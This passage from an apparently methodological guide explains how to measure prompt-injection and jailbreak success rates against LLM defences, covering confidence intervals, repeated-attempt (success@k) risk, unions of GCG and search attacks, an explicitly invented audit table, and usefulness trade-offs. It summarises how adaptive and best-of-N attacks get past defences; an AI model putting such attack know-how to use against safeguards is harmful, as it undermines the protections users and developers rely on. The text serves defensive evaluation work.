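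The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of the ones the tester cares about. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, computes its intervals from 5,000 results (1,000 prompts with five random seeds each). If all five seeds for a prompt always gave the same result, the study would have only 1,000 independent results, and the interval should be more than twice as wide. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that correlated attempts and mixed cases weaken the interval's usual meaning. A tester can allow for correlation by resampling whole groups of related cases, but if every group has the same result, the resampled interval shrinks to a single point even though the true rate is still uncertain.

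Variation between attacks can matter just as much. In *The Framing Gap*, a plain written instruction made Llama-3.1-8B leak data in 70% of trials, while instructions hidden in the page's code or placed in a document's footer never worked. A rate pooled across attacks depends heavily on how many of each kind the tester included. The paper identifies three sources of variation in its results, notes that a Wilson interval captures only one of them, and treats its pooled rates as descriptive.

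Testers sometimes choose difficult cases to save money. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran its static attacks on 420 cases, but its adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of that increase may come from the choice of cases, so 41.8% is not an estimate of the success rate on ordinary tasks.

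### Thirty cases in Composable Trust

Shkolnikov also tested his defence with adaptive attacks. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters wrote up to ten attacks for each of 30 scenarios. The white-box attacker had a reconstructed copy of the prompts that strip commands from untrusted text, but it did not compute gradients. The black-box attacker saw only the replies and a grader's verdict on whether each attempt had worked.

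In each test, the defence stopped 26 of 30 attacks (87%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 95%). These tests are too small to show whether knowing the prompts helps the attacker. If they are treated as separate samples, either attacker could plausibly be ahead by up to 18 percentage points. A tester would need about 230 scenarios for each attacker to have a good chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 13% to 23%.

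The sample is also too small to show whether adaptation helped. The defence had stopped 94% of static attacks, with an interval of 88% to 97%, and the drop to 87% could be due to chance. A third attacker, who could write in several untrusted sources at once, broke none of the 30 scenarios. This attacker could have left all but one source empty and copied a successful attack from the other tests, so the zero probably reflects a weak search. Even taken at face value, zero successes in 30 scenarios is consistent with a success rate of up to 11%.

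Shkolnikov supports the claim about actions with a proof as well as a test. He reports that none of 12 attempts got an unauthorised action past the separate program, which on its own would leave an upper limit of 24% on the success rate. He proves that untrusted text cannot authorise an action under the program's rules, by checking 8,729 input configurations and extending the result to longer inputs. If the program follows those rules and the labels are correct, the small number of attempts does not matter.

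### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try many times needs only one success. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

success@k = 1 − (1 − ASR)^k

With an ASR of 2% and 50 attempts, success@50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6%. Yang and colleagues use this formula for a universal suffix that an attacker reuses on k different prompts. They calculate the interval for success@k by applying the formula to both ends of the ASR's Wilson interval. If the 2% came from one success in 50 cases, the interval for the ASR is 0.4% to 10.5%, and the interval for success@50 is about 16% to more than 99%.

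Attempts are not independent when some prompts are much easier to attack than others and the attacker keeps trying the same one. Suppose an attack works half the time on 4% of prompts and never on the rest, so its average ASR is 2%. An attacker who tries it once on each of 50 randomly chosen prompts has the 63.6% chance above, but one who tries it 50 times on a single randomly chosen prompt has only a 4% chance, because the attack never works on 96% of prompts.

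*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability. It makes a few attempts at each request, fits a curve to the spread of these probabilities, and uses the curve to predict the success rate over many attempts. The spread can matter more than the average. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a Llama-2 model's choice of tokens more random, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% in most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose because fewer requests had a success probability close to zero.

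The outcomes of attempts on different users can also be correlated. If a company changes its system prompt in a way that stops the attacker's text from working, the text fails for every user at once. The average success rate over many products would then be a poor guide to the rate for any one of them.

An adaptive search also breaks the assumption, because each attempt depends on earlier ones. *Cortex* therefore counts a complete adaptive attack, with its fixed budget, as one trial. If a search succeeds on its 300th attempt, the tester should record one broken case at a budget of 300, not a success rate of one in 300.

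When the attempts are independent, the tester can estimate success@k from the recorded results without first calculating an ASR. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120 = 53%. Putting the 20% rate into the earlier formula gives 49%, which is slightly low because that method tends to underestimate success@k in small samples.

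Comparing attacks with different numbers of attempts can make the weaker one look stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a jailbreak success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for another method. GCG had one reply per request, while the other method could choose the best of 392. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. In their own test on a Llama-2 model, repeating each request 50 times without modification succeeded for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, although that study used a different judge.

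### An invented audit

Suppose a developer audits an adapter on 50 AlpacaFarm items with four attacks: handwritten templates, ordinary GCG, GCG with a loss fitted to the defence, and a search in which a language model rewrites the injection. The two GCG attacks use the attacker described at the start of this section. The results below are invented.

| Attack | Items broken | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
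| Static templates | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| GCG | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2–16% |
| Fitted loss | 9 of 50 | 18% | 10–31% |
| Search | 14 of 50 | 28% | 17–42% |
| At least one of the four | 19 of 50 | 38% | 26–52% |

The main result is the union, meaning the 19 items that at least one attack broke, rather than the 13% average success rate or the best single attack's 28%. The tester cannot calculate the union from the separate rates, so they have to record which items each attack broke.

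Suppose the fitted loss broke nine items, the same three as GCG and six more. The search broke 14, and together they broke 19, so four items fell to both. The search broke ten items that the fitted loss missed, and the fitted loss broke five that the search missed. McNemar's test, which *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses to compare attacks, uses only these 15 items. If the two attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time. The audit therefore does not establish that the search is stronger, but all 19 items still count as broken.

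The union also accumulates the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, each attack adds about one false success among 50 items. The tester should run every apparently successful text again on the complete system and read the reply.

A fifth attack could raise the union but not lower it. The interval of 26% to 52% accounts for the choice of items, but not for attacks the tester left out. Because the union depends on which attacks are included, two defences are comparable only if each faces the same kinds of attack, adapted to it with equal effort and budget. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so a union over all their methods might have been higher than the success rates they reported.

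### Usefulness

A defence can lower the ASR by making the model worse at everything. As Rando and colleagues note, a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A tester therefore needs to measure how many ordinary tasks the model completes with and without an attack.

The next table adds a stricter version of the adapter to the invented audit. The last column counts an item only if every attack failed and the model completed the user's task each time. All figures are out of 50.

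| Model | Broken by any attack | Clean tasks completed | Secure and useful under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Adapter | 19 | 44 | 27 |
| Stricter adapter | 8 | 25 | 20 |
| Model that refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter adapter has a much lower ASR than the original, and the model that refuses everything has the lowest. But the stricter adapter completes only about half of the clean tasks, and it is both secure and useful on fewer attacked items than the original. For an assistant that summarises documents, the original is probably the better choice, though its 19 broken items may still be too many for release. For an agent that can move money, a developer might reasonably accept the stricter adapter's loss of usefulness or keep the agent away from untrusted text.

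The last column requires a way to check, separately from the attack, whether the agent completed the user's task. *Cortex* does not report such a measure because its record of an attack cannot show whether the agent completed that task.

The clean tasks also have to depend on untrusted data. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing what the agent reads. Those benchmarks mostly put the complete task in the user's request, so ignoring the documents barely lowers the score. The researchers built AgentPI, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. A defence that ignores all outside text would fail these tasks.

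For defences that control an agent's actions, Narisetty and colleagues propose reporting how much of the undefended agent's usefulness remains, how often the system asks the user for approval, and how much delay or computation the defence adds. Frequent requests for approval slow the work and give the attacker more opportunities to trick the user into agreeing.

Usefulness scores also need confidence intervals. Shkolnikov reports that his defence lowered the quality of ordinary answers from 77% to 73%. With 30 clean cases, that is a drop from 23 acceptable answers to 22. The Wilson interval for 22 of 30 runs from 56% to 86%, so the test cannot distinguish a negligible drop in quality from a large one.

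### What a credible report discloses

- The attacker's goal, knowledge and writable text, with the exact versions of the model, adapter and prompt template. Rando and colleagues warn that companies often update closed models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce.
- The number of optimised tokens, steps, candidates, queries and restarts for each attack, and anything the attacker carried over between cases.
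- The success rule and the judge's error rates on each model.
- How the tester chose the cases, and whether each attack was optimised for one prompt or tested on held-out prompts.
- The number of cases broken and attempted for each attack and for the union, with intervals and item-by-item results.
- Evidence that each attack works properly, including its results on the base model.
- Usefulness with and without attacks, compared with the base model, and the added cost and delay.
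- Relevant attacks that the tester did not run, and the reason for leaving them out.
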